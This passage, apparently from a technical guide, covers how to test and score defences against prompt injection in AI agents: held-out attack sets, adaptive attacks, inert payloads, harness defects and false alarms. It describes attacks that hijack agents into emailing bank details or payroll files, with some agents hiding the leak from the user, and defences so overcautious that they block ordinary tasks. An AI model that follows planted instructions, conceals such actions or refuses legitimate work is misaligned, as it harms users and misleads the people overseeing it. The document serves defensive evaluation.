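| Environments | Whether an attack developed on email also works on banking or travel |
| Techniques | Whether a defence resists kinds of attack it did not train on |
| Models | Whether an attack transfers |

CAISI tested its attacks on tasks and environments it hadn't used to develop them. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from Workspace, AgentDojo's simulated office, and tried them on the remaining tasks. The target was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

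These scores are out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. The developers had not tuned the attacks on the held-out tasks, so the increase cannot come from payloads that fit only a few familiar cases. The experiment used the same model throughout, so it did not test whether the attacks transfer to other models.

If a corpus contains near-copies, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the held-out set. For example, if a tester held out a random fifth of the Gray Swan attacks, about 13 of the 63 simulation attacks would be held out and the other 50 would be available for training. A defence could then do well on those 13 by recognising the template. The tester should group near-copies first and put each whole group on one side of the split. To test resistance to new techniques, the tester must also keep every attack that uses a held-out technique out of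 training, including attacks that combine it with others.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers change a defence each time they see its score on the set, they gradually tune it to those cases, even if they never read the payloads. Testers can slow this down by using one set for routine decisions and saving another for the final measurement.

### Why a fixed set ages

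Even a well-designed attack corpus becomes easier for models to resist over time, because developers train models on published attacks while attackers move on to new ones. AgentDojo's best-known payload hijacked an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 4 of 97 scenarios.

A defence can also get a low score while stopping little beyond the attacks in the test set. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack suited to each defence and ran it with plenty of computing power, revising the attempts as they went. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

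Several of those defences protected agents on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks parts of the input to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Success rates for AgentDojo's fixed attacks were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%. They succeeded less often against PIGuard, a detector, at 71%.

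These increases occur because an adaptive attacker both writes better payloads and gets many more attempts. Real attackers may not be able to watch an agent fail hundreds of times. Still, the results show that a score near zero on a fixed set is very weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a determined attacker.

More recent defences have done better. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's hundreds of attempts raised the number of hijacked scenarios only from 4 to 6 out of 97, and the other adaptive attackers did no better. Against models given PIPETTE's full training, attacks succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 difficult tasks. In both studies, though, a fairly small open-weight model wrote the adaptive attacks, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often. Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test can never prove a defence secure, only show that determined attempts to break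 it failed.

### Catching regressions and refreshing the corpus

A fixed set of attacks is still good at catching regressions, which are old weaknesses that return after a change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. Because the attacks stay the same, a clear rise in their success rate suggests that the agent has become more vulnerable. Running them also takes little compute, so a developer can save the adaptive attacker for major releases.

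Each saved attack needs a baseline success rate from several runs. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many did not work again. If an attack succeeds in 6 of 20 runs before an update and 5 of 20 afterwards, the update may not have improved anything. Running the attack only once on each version could easily have made the update look like a fix or a new fault.

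Dziemian and colleagues plan to keep up with new techniques by holding more competitions, with quarterly updates, new scenarios and the latest models. A smaller team could run an automated attacker about as often, look for empty cells in its grid and add new attacks by hand.

Testers should score old and new attacks separately. Suppose 2 of 100 old attacks succeed against an agent, and the tester adds 50 new ones, of which 10 succeed. The combined success rate is 12 in 150, or 8%. Anyone comparing that with last quarter's 2% would conclude that the agent had become less secure, when only the test set had changed.

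## Running and scoring the tests correctly and safely

Attack tests can do real damage if testers run them carelessly. A faulty test can also go unnoticed, because it still produces a percentage even if, for example, half the payloads were missing.

### Keeping a successful attack harmless

Testers simulate the tools or isolate the agent, and they also invent the accounts and files it uses. Nguyen and colleagues give every run a new container in which the agent can write only to temporary storage. They also limit network access, turns and spending, and freeze the container before scoring it.

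In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions with agents that operate phones. The agents used 13 real Android apps on emulated phones, but the web pages were stored copies and the chat and social media services ran on local servers. A phishing message sent by a hijacked agent therefore could not reach the public.

A made-up address for the attacker may belong to somebody, or somebody may register it later. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".invalid" and ".example", under which nobody can register an address. Blocking network access protects against other risks, such as an agent downloading a program from elsewhere. The block normally applies only to the tools, because the application still has to contact the model, often on a provider's servers. In that case, the provider receives whatever the agent reads, which is another reason to use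 fictitious data.

After each case, the tester resets the files, the databases and any memory the agent keeps. Otherwise, an attack that plants an instruction in memory could affect every later case. The agent should also have no access to the answers. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that converts ordinary agent tests into injection tests, copies a programming task's checks into the container only after the agent has finished. In one of its attacks, an agent ran an injected command that copied a system account file, but the copy did no harm because the container was disposable.

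### Inert payloads

Antivirus testers faced this problem decades ago. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research organisation EICAR, offers a harmless 68-character file that most antivirus programs treat as a virus by agreement. When run, it prints a short message. EICAR compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

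An inert payload applies the same idea to agents. It is an instruction to do something harmless and easy to recognise, such as writing a particular code word. HOL's *Canary Commons* is a public collection of 100 such cases, each with its own marker and a description of the correct behaviour. The cases cover documentation, pull requests and issues, MCP tools, agent skills, software packages, and stored memory. Each instruction is to repeat the marker, save it for future sessions, or send it to an address ending in ".invalid". None of the cases contains a real password or a destructive command.

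The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Its 25 documentation cases use six basic requests and vary the marker and the presentation. Five of these cases are held out, and all five use the same presentation and repeat requests that appear in the training cases.

*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing standards body AMTSO, explains that detecting the EICAR file shows only that a scanner is installed and active, not that it can detect any real virus.

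Inert payloads have a similar limit, because a model may treat a harmless request differently from a damaging one. An agent might repeat a code word but refuse to email bank details to a stranger, in which case the inert test overstates the risk. The test could also understate the risk if the model recognises the marker as part of a test.

Defences raise the same difficulty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a filter that rewrites tool output to remove hostile instructions. On Agent Security Bench, an older test set, the filter did not remove some attacks because the tools they promoted did nothing harmful, but the test set counted every use of those tools as a successful attack.

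A payload's wording can also affect models in opposite ways. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) compared plain hidden instructions with ones that openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The hostile wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for a Claude Opus model but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for a Claude Sonnet model. The experiment varied the wording and not the harm, so it is only indirect evidence about inert payloads, but it suggests that testers can't apply the same correction to every model's results.

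A tester can measure resistance to a damaging request by making the request realistic and the environment fake, as with the dummy payroll file. Inert payloads are better for EICAR's original purpose, such as checking that a filter is on and that the logs record what they should. The filter should not be set to let marked tests through, because a real attack could carry the same mark. A computer worm once began with the EICAR string, and many antivirus products identified it as the harmless test file.

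### Attacks that never reached the agent

An isolated test can still measure the wrong thing. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), independent researcher Shaw audited one prompt-injection test set and its harness, the software that sets up each case, runs the agent and calculates the scores. Shaw found four defects, each of which produced believable numbers.

The first was that most of the payloads were never inserted. Each case described its injection point in free text, but the harness inserted the payload only if the description matched one of four phrases in its code. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. This happened to 39 of the 43 payloads (91%). The harness still ran those cases, using a default environment that contained one fixed payload, and counted them as attacks. The published results therefore included many tests of that same payload, while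 readers thought they were seeing a varied set of attacks.

A defence can also look perfect when the payload never reaches the model. In the MetaPI tests, Wang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the task as a program without seeing any tool output. But many of CaMeL's runs never reached the injection point. The harness could also log the altered text as delivered, and the connecting software could then give the model the original.

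Runs in which the agent never reaches the payload have to be reported, because excluding them raises the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent was not capable enough to reach it. Their weakest agent failed to reach the payload in 53 of 142 cases and carried out at least part of the attack in 36. Its attack success rate was 40.4% based on the remaining 89 cases, and would have been 25.4% based on all 142.

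### Scoring the tool instead of the action

The audited harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of the arguments. In one of Shaw's examples, a user asks an agent to work through a checklist and confirm that each supplier is in a database. The checklist contains a hidden comment with instructions to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to an outsider. Both tasks require the database tool, so the harness would count the attack as successful even if the agent ignored the comment and only looked up the suppliers' names.

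Shaw scored the same 258 stored attack runs both ways. Scoring by tool name counted 56 of them (21.7%) as successful attacks, while scoring by arguments counted only 3 (1.2%). The eighteenfold difference could easily change in a larger test because it depends on those three successes. The 53 wrongly counted runs are firmer evidence of the problem. The size of the error in another test set would depend on how often the user and the attacker need the same tool.

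Agent Security Bench had a related fault. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, and counted their use as a successful attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3% when the older GPT-4o could choose its own tools.

Running each task without a payload can expose such faults. In MetaPI, Wang and colleagues exclude any attack whose success condition is already true in the clean run. They also compare arguments, but for most text they check whether the argument contains the attacker's exact value, which would miss a paraphrase.

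### Errors counted as false rejections

The third defect affected the ordinary tasks. Every case shared one small set of files, emails and database records, so many tasks referred to things that did not exist. When the agent got a "file not found" error and could not finish, the harness recorded a false rejection by the defence. The harness even reported many false rejections for an agent with no defence, which was an obvious sign that something was wrong.

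The same measure penalised models that could not produce a tool call, so Shaw first gave each model ten trivial tasks. Gemma4 12B, which the earlier evaluation had described as unable to use tools, made valid calls in all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made none, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of counting its inaction as resistance.

Removing environment errors and incapable models lowered the measured false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7% over 282 ordinary runs, but the correction is incomplete. In Shaw's new tests, GPT-5.6 Terra still has a false-rejection rate of 7.7% with no defence, which is impossible by Shaw's own argument. This rate measures unfinished tasks, so a tester would have to compare it with a defended agent's rate to estimate what the defence blocked.

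A payload can also make the user's task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes AgentDojo cases in which the payload replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill. An agent that ignored the attack still could not pay the bill correctly. Adding the payload next to the original text avoids this.

### No record of the runs

The old harness saved only overall percentages. Nobody could look up which tool calls an agent had made or what a defence had blocked, so readers could not see the other defects in the published results. Shaw found them by comparing the program's code with its data.

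Shaw's replacement saves a trace of every run, including the environment, each tool call with its arguments and result, any decision to block a call, the final reply, and the outcome of each part of the success check. A separate record identifies the model, the defence, and the versions of the test set and code. A tester who finds a scoring mistake can use the traces to correct old results without running the agent again. This doesn't work for a test whose payload was missing, because the trace can't show what the agent would have done with it.

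### The repaired format and its checks

A correctly formatted test case can still measure nothing, so Shaw's new format replaces vague descriptions with fields that the harness can check before a run. The table shows the supplier checklist in this format, with a placeholder for the payload.

| Field | Supplier example | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The checklist and a table of invented suppliers | It contains what the user's task needs |
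| Injection point | The exact path of the checklist file | The file exists and the task requires reading it |
| Payload | [instruction to email the bank details to the attacker] | The harness can place it at the injection point |
| User's task | Read the file, query the database, write the file | The environment can support these steps |
| Attacker's success condition | An email call with the attacker's domain in the recipient field | The named tool, and any named database column, exists |

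If a check fails, the harness rejects the test set before producing any score. These checks would have caught the 39 missing payloads immediately.

If a success condition covers several arguments, a single tool call must satisfy all of them. Suppose the condition is an email to an outsider that contains an account number. An agent might legitimately email a delivery date to a supplier and an account number to a colleague. A scorer that checked for the outside recipient and the account number separately would find both, even though neither email is a leak.

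The checks cannot show whether the condition covers every way of causing the harm, such as copying the bank details into a file the attacker can read. Shaw's measure of ordinary work counts the user's task as complete if the agent used the required tools, even if it wrote the wrong thing in the file. The new attack check removes this fault only from the scoring of attacks.

### From 62.8% to 0%

The largest change was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Attacks on it succeeded 62.8% of the time in the old harness, but none of the 43 attacks in Shaw's new tests succeeded. The model could use tools, and it opened the hostile content in 41 of the 43 cases. It also completed the user's task in 72% of them, so it wasn't failing at everything.

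The two figures come from different runs. Shaw built a new set of cases, so the drop reflects better scoring, working delivery and different attacks together. The old figure was clearly unreliable, but the comparison does not show how much each defect added to it.

The 0% result also doesn't mean that the model is secure. Shaw describes the new payloads as subtle, multi-step instructions, which a small model may have been unable to follow. The same model was easy to hijack in the long-document experiments described earlier.

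Shaw also compared three defences on GPT-5.6 Terra. One checks arguments against fixed rules, one gives the agent only the tools that the user's request seems to need, and one asks a second model to approve each call.

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 43 | Unfinished ordinary tasks, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Argument rules | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted tools | 0 | 3 |
| Approval by a second model | 1 | 6 |

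Restricting the tools stopped the only successful attack, but a difference of one attack is too small to justify choosing a defence, and Shaw does not use it to rank them. The second model blocked about 6% of legitimate calls and missed the attack. With Llama 3.1 8B, restricting the tools raised the number of unfinished tasks from one to two out of 12.

The audit is also limited because a single author examined one test set, using an environment with only five tools and attacks that did not adapt to the defences. It shows that these defects can occur together and go unnoticed, but not how common they are. The faults in Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo suggest that this test set was not an isolated case.

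### Programmatic checks and model judges

A programmatic check compares a tool call or the final state of the environment with a fixed condition. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to foresee what a successful attack will look like. A judging model can read the whole run and recognise a leak in paraphrased text, but its errors are harder to predict.

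A model judge's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a model judge 2,160 customer-service runs twice. Its two verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database and required actions only 56.2% of the time. The runs contained no prompt injections, but they did include unauthorised actions, such as an agent politely cancelling a booking against the airline's policy.

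Two people labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on how much of the transcript it received. The strongest judge that Im tested still passed 6. When it also received the airline's or shop's policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs.

A simple rule, which compared whether a task should change the database with whether the agent had changed it, also caught all 11. That was guaranteed, because Im included only runs with an unexpected change. A more informative comparison uses the 53 runs in which, according to the human labels, the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The simple rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's own scoring caught 40, and the original judge caught 6 to 9, depending on its set-up.

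Other judges have done much better. GPT-5.5 agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions in *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which gives the judge specific criteria. Agreement seems to depend on the kind of question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed strongly with people on concrete matters, such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled when they had to follow a long log from start to finish.

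Judges can also produce too many false positives. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels on whether an agent's memory had made it behave unsafely, using 855 pairs of responses. The judge found all 81 cases the human annotator had identified but also flagged 80 others, so it would have put the rate at 18.8%, about double the annotator's 9.5%. A small, untested model can be an even worse judge. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one such model did little better on most kinds of case than always giving the most common answer.

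A tester can use programs to score everything that has a clear condition and use the judge only for the rest. Wang and colleagues could score 149 of the 183 MetaPI attacks from tool calls alone. Chen and colleagues check the phone's final state first and send only unclear runs to a judge, which matched a human's label in 92.1% of 76 such cases. The judge should receive a narrow question with explicit exclusions, such as runs in which the agent only notices or quotes the payload. Because the judge also reads the payload, the tester should check by hand that the attack hasn't influenced the verdict.

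### A scale of outcomes

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how far an attack got. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* notes that WASP, a test set for web agents, separates partial progress from reaching the attacker's goal. A tester can get more detail by recording the furthest point each run reached. The table does this for 50 invented runs of the inbox case, in which a hostile email asks for the payroll file.

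| Outcome | Evidence in the trace | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the payload | The hostile email is absent from the model's input | 3 |
| Ignores the payload | No mention of it and no related tool call | 30 |
| Repeats the text | The summary mentions the request, but the agent does not act on it | 8 |
| Proposes the action and is blocked | The agent requests the email, but the application refuses to send it | 4 |
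| Completes the action and reveals it | The file is sent, and the final reply mentions this | 2 |
| Completes the action and conceals it | The file is sent, and the final reply leaves this out | 3 |

The agent sent the file in 5 of the 50 runs (10%) but tried to send it in 9 (18%). A tester who searched the transcripts for the attacker's address would count 17 runs (34%) if the eight summaries quoted it.

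A text search can't reliably score Canary Commons cases that ask the agent to return a marker. HOL's expected behaviour is that the agent should not produce the marker merely because the hostile content asked for it, but the search will find the marker both in the output of an agent that obeyed and in the output of one that warned the user about it. Cases that require the marker in a tool call are easier to score.

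Concealment matters because many users read only the final reply. In the Gray Swan competition, most attacks had to be concealed to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check for the harmful action and a model to score the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment. They set the pass mark at 7 based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

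Gemini 2.5 Pro's published attack success rate of 8.5% therefore understates how often it acted on an attack. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 0.5%, but only 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the check on the reply, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

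In the one successful attack in Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent leaked the data and reported only that it had finished the user's task. Testers can also record whether an agent tells the user about attacks it blocks. An agent that silently ignores a hostile email from a supplier's real account protects the payroll file, but the user doesn't learn that someone may have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

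## Measuring whether ordinary tasks still work

An agent can have an attack success rate of 0% and still not be much use. It might refuse to open any email, so it never acts on a hostile one, or it might not be capable enough to attach the payroll file an attacker asks for.

Both problems appear in published results. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as shopping, managing code and paying bills. Attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, two models from 2024, but with no attack present, Claude completed 60% of the tasks and Llama only 10%. The paper also tested CaMeL, a defense that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any tool output. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any of the four models in the main comparison, but none of the models completed a task.

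### Benign utility and utility under attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment for measuring security and usefulness together. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The researchers paired each user task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. Without the payload, each case becomes an ordinary task again, so the same 97 tasks can test both security and usefulness.

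Two short programs score each run. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Neither relies on a model as a judge, because an attack could influence that model.

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task in run $i$ and 0 if it does not. Benign utility is the average over $M$ runs with no attack, and utility under attack is the average over $N$ runs with one:

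$$\text{BU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{UA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Debenedetti and colleagues use a stricter version of utility under attack, which counts a run only if the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. If the only side effect that matters is the attacker's goal, and $s_i$ is 1 when the attack succeeds, this becomes

$$\text{UA}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

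The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. He and colleagues use the looser one, which counts a completed task even if the attack also succeeded. Their strongest adaptive attack hijacked an undefended agent built on Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of 40 cases, while the agent completed the user's task in 39, so at most 12 runs completed the task without being hijacked. After PIPETTE's training, the agent completed the user's task in 36 cases and the attack succeeded in 2, so at least 34 runs completed the task without being hijacked. Training therefore slightly lowers the score on the looser measure but greatly raises it on the stricter one.

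### Four sets of runs

A tester measures how much a defence interferes with ordinary tasks by running the same tasks with and without the defence, and with and without an attack. These are invented results for 100 tasks.

| | No attack | Attack present |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 tasks completed | 70 tasks completed, 30 attacks succeed |
| Defence | 77 tasks completed | 35 tasks completed, 1 attack succeeds |

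With no attack, the agent completes three fewer tasks when the defence is on. With an attack, the defence prevents almost all the hijacking but halves the number of tasks the agent completes. Someone could therefore stop a company from answering its suppliers by sending text that triggers the defence. A tester who measured only benign utility and the attack success rate would miss this.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern with the detector PromptGuard. An agent built on Qwen3-4B completed 63.92% of AgentDojo's clean tasks with the detector and 61.86% without it. They then attacked both versions with ChatInject's forged role markers. Only 1 of 420 attacks succeeded against the agent with PromptGuard, but that agent completed 16.19% of the user's tasks, compared with 31.90% for the undefended agent. When PromptGuard flags a tool output, the application discards all of it, including the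 information the user needs. If a mail tool returned eight messages together, one hostile message could cause the application to discard the other seven.

The undefended runs are the baseline for these comparisons. Without them, a task that fails because of a missing file, as in Shaw's audit, might count as a false rejection.

Agents also vary from run to run. PromptGuard's apparent improvement on clean tasks is only two tasks, 62 against 60, while the 95% margin of error on a single result from 97 tasks is about ten percentage points. Repeating each task several times and comparing the results task by task can show whether a net loss of three tasks means that the defence always breaks the same three, or that the agent lost 13 and gained 10 largely by chance.

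*AgentShield* (2026) describes a defence that sets traps for hijacked agents. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks five times each with the defence on and no attack, then calculated a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for rare events. If all 485 runs were independent and none produced a false alarm, the upper end of a 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.8%. But five runs of one task are less informative than runs of five different tasks. With only 97 independent results and no false alarms, the upper end would be 3.8%.

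### How false alarms add up

A false rejection can block a document, a tool call or a whole task. Whatever the tester counts, the rate is

$$\text{False rejection rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate items blocked}}{\text{legitimate items tested}}$$

For a detector that labels inputs, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Because most inputs are harmless, even a rate that looks low in a test can produce more false alarms than people can handle.

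Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 inputs in a month, of which 100 contain attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs.

| | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Allowed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At two minutes each, the month's alarms would take a person about 336 hours to review. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that frequent false alarms can eventually lead people to abandon a detector.

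Catching more attacks would barely help, because a detector that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would cut that to about 100. The problem would not show up in a balanced test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, where the original detector would raise 90 true alarms and about one false one.

False alarms also accumulate within a task. If a detector flags each harmless document with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that it interrupts a task with $n$ documents is

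$$P(\text{interrupted}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a task that reads 20 documents with a 1% false positive rate, this is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

| False positive rate | 5 documents | 20 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

A detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one harmless document in 2,000, to interrupt only 1% of tasks with 20 documents.

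### Detectors on real tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured these effects for 15 detectors. AgentDojo lists correct tool calls for each user task. Liu ran those calls without a model or an attack, which produced 339 tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. The table gives the results for four detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, the score above which it flags an input. The last column uses a threshold chosen to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

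| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flagged output | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. With that average, the formula predicts that ProtectAI v2 would interrupt 71% of tasks, close to the measured 69.1%. For PIGuard, it predicts about 71%, well above the measured 59.8%. The formula is only a rough guide because tasks vary in length and false alarms can cluster in the same tasks.

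In one banking task, the agent changes the user's password and the tool returns a short confirmation. PIGuard gave this confirmation the highest possible injection score. Such errors are easy to miss in tests on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, far below its rate on AgentDojo's outputs.

The two detectors in the table with few false positives also caught far more attacks, so developers don't always have to choose between security and usefulness. But the detection rates are less dependable. On BIPIA, an older set of injected emails, tables and code, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Liu also tested the detectors on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67 when detectors were ranked by false positives and 0.28 when they were ranked by attacks caught.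 Liu chose the 1% thresholds on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, which favours the detectors, and the attacks did not adapt to them.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. By that measure, PIGuard would leave at most 40.2% of AgentDojo's clean tasks unblocked. But He and colleagues' agent completed 63.92% of them with PIGuard switched on. Their agent continued after losing a flagged output, and some tasks can be completed without that output. For example, an agent asked to change a bank password has already done so by the time the bank's confirmation message arrives. The studies may also have used different detector settings. Testers therefore need to run the whole agent with their intended response to a flag, whether that is discarding the text, stopping the task or asking the user.

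Results on short outputs may not apply to long documents. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on the papers, CVs and email threads in LongPIBench. Two detectors flagged every document and two others flagged none, whether or not the document contained an attack. Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents, depending on the task. Length may not be the only reason for these errors, since the content and the way the software divides long text also matter.

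### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

A detector can learn to treat particular words as signs of an attack, and then flag harmless prompts that contain them. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu built a set of hard negatives called NotInject to test for this error. They looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. This left 113 trigger words, such as "ignore". A model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and people checked them.

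All 339 sentences are harmless, so every alarm is false. The open detectors that Li and Liu tested in 2024 were right less than 60% of the time. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for eight guard models, which screen text for unsafe content in general. Six of them appear here, including the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
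|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% (2 of 113) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) | 2.65% (3) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) | 0.00% (0) |

Granite's increase is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. But the three groups contain different sentences, and those with three trigger words may also be longer or stranger. A tester could isolate the effect of a trigger word by replacing "ignore" with "skip" in the same sentence and checking whether the verdict changes. Granite's average confidence in its false alarms was between 61% and 71%, so a higher threshold might remove many of them, but it might also let more attacks through.

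A false-positive rate of zero doesn't show that a guard model can recognise injections, because a model that never flags anything would also score zero. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested older detectors on requests to six kinds of assistant, such as a travel assistant. Fmops flagged none of the harmless requests and missed every attack. The original Prompt Guard caught every attack but also flagged every harmless request for four of the assistants.

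Good results on NotInject don't guarantee good results in an agent. Li and Liu trained a detector, InjecGuard, to avoid trigger-word errors, and it classified 87% of NotInject's sentences correctly. Liu found that InjecGuard gives the same scores as PIGuard, the detector that flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Those outputs are mostly records, lists and confirmations, which look quite different from NotInject's sentences.

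### Instructions the agent should follow

Some legitimate content contains instructions that an agent must follow to finish its job. For example, a shop may ask the customer to enter a one-time code from an email, or a code repository may reject an update with a message to download the latest version first.

Most test sets contain few helpful instructions in tool outputs, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction there. AgentDojo also favours defences that fix the plan in advance, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to AgentDyn (Li et al.). AgentDyn's test set has 60 user tasks and 560 injection cases across shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

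This table shows AgentDyn's results for each defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the main comparison. MetaSecAlign is a separate model with its own defensive training.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.67% | 56.95% | 20.61% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 51.67% | 49.08% | 23.94% |
| Spotlighting | 58.33% | 52.61% | 16.87% |
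| ProtectAI detector | 1.67% | 0.74% | 0.69% |
| PIGuard detector | 11.67% | 2.17% | 1.83% |
| PromptGuard 2 detector | 58.33% | 17.18% | 14.50% |
| Tool filter | 1.67% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 25.00% | 16.06% | 1.59% |
| DRIFT | 36.67% | 33.04% | 1.09% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |

Small differences in benign utility mean little, since each task is worth 1.67 percentage points. The undefended agent even appears to do better under attack, probably because its clean score comes from 60 runs, while its score under attack is an average over 560.

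The larger differences reflect how the defences work. ProtectAI and PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. PromptGuard 2 allowed most of these instructions, but when it detected an attack, the agent lost the surrounding information, as in He and colleagues' test.

With the tool filter, the model chooses the tools it expects to need before it reads any outside content. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5% on AgentDojo. In AgentDyn, an agent may discover only at checkout that it needs to read an email, and by then it no longer has the email tool. The filter also cannot stop an attack that requires the same tools as the user's task, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases.

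CaMeL's fixed plan causes a similar problem. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues' Qwen3-4B agent completed 57.73% of clean tasks with CaMeL, only four tasks fewer than without it. Progent and DRIFT, which can adjust their restrictions during a task, preserved more of the agent's usefulness. But Progent tended to block needed tools late in long tasks, and DRIFT still depended partly on its initial plan.

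Using a better model does not make up for an overcautious detector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67% of the tasks with no defence, 13.33% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI. AgentDyn's standard attack succeeded only 0.9% of the time against the undefended agent, so ProtectAI could prevent very few of these attacks, and it stopped the agent from completing any of the 43 ordinary tasks it had completed with no defence. Stronger attacks might make ProtectAI more worthwhile, although the researchers' own adaptive attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time.

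### Who decides that an instruction is legitimate?

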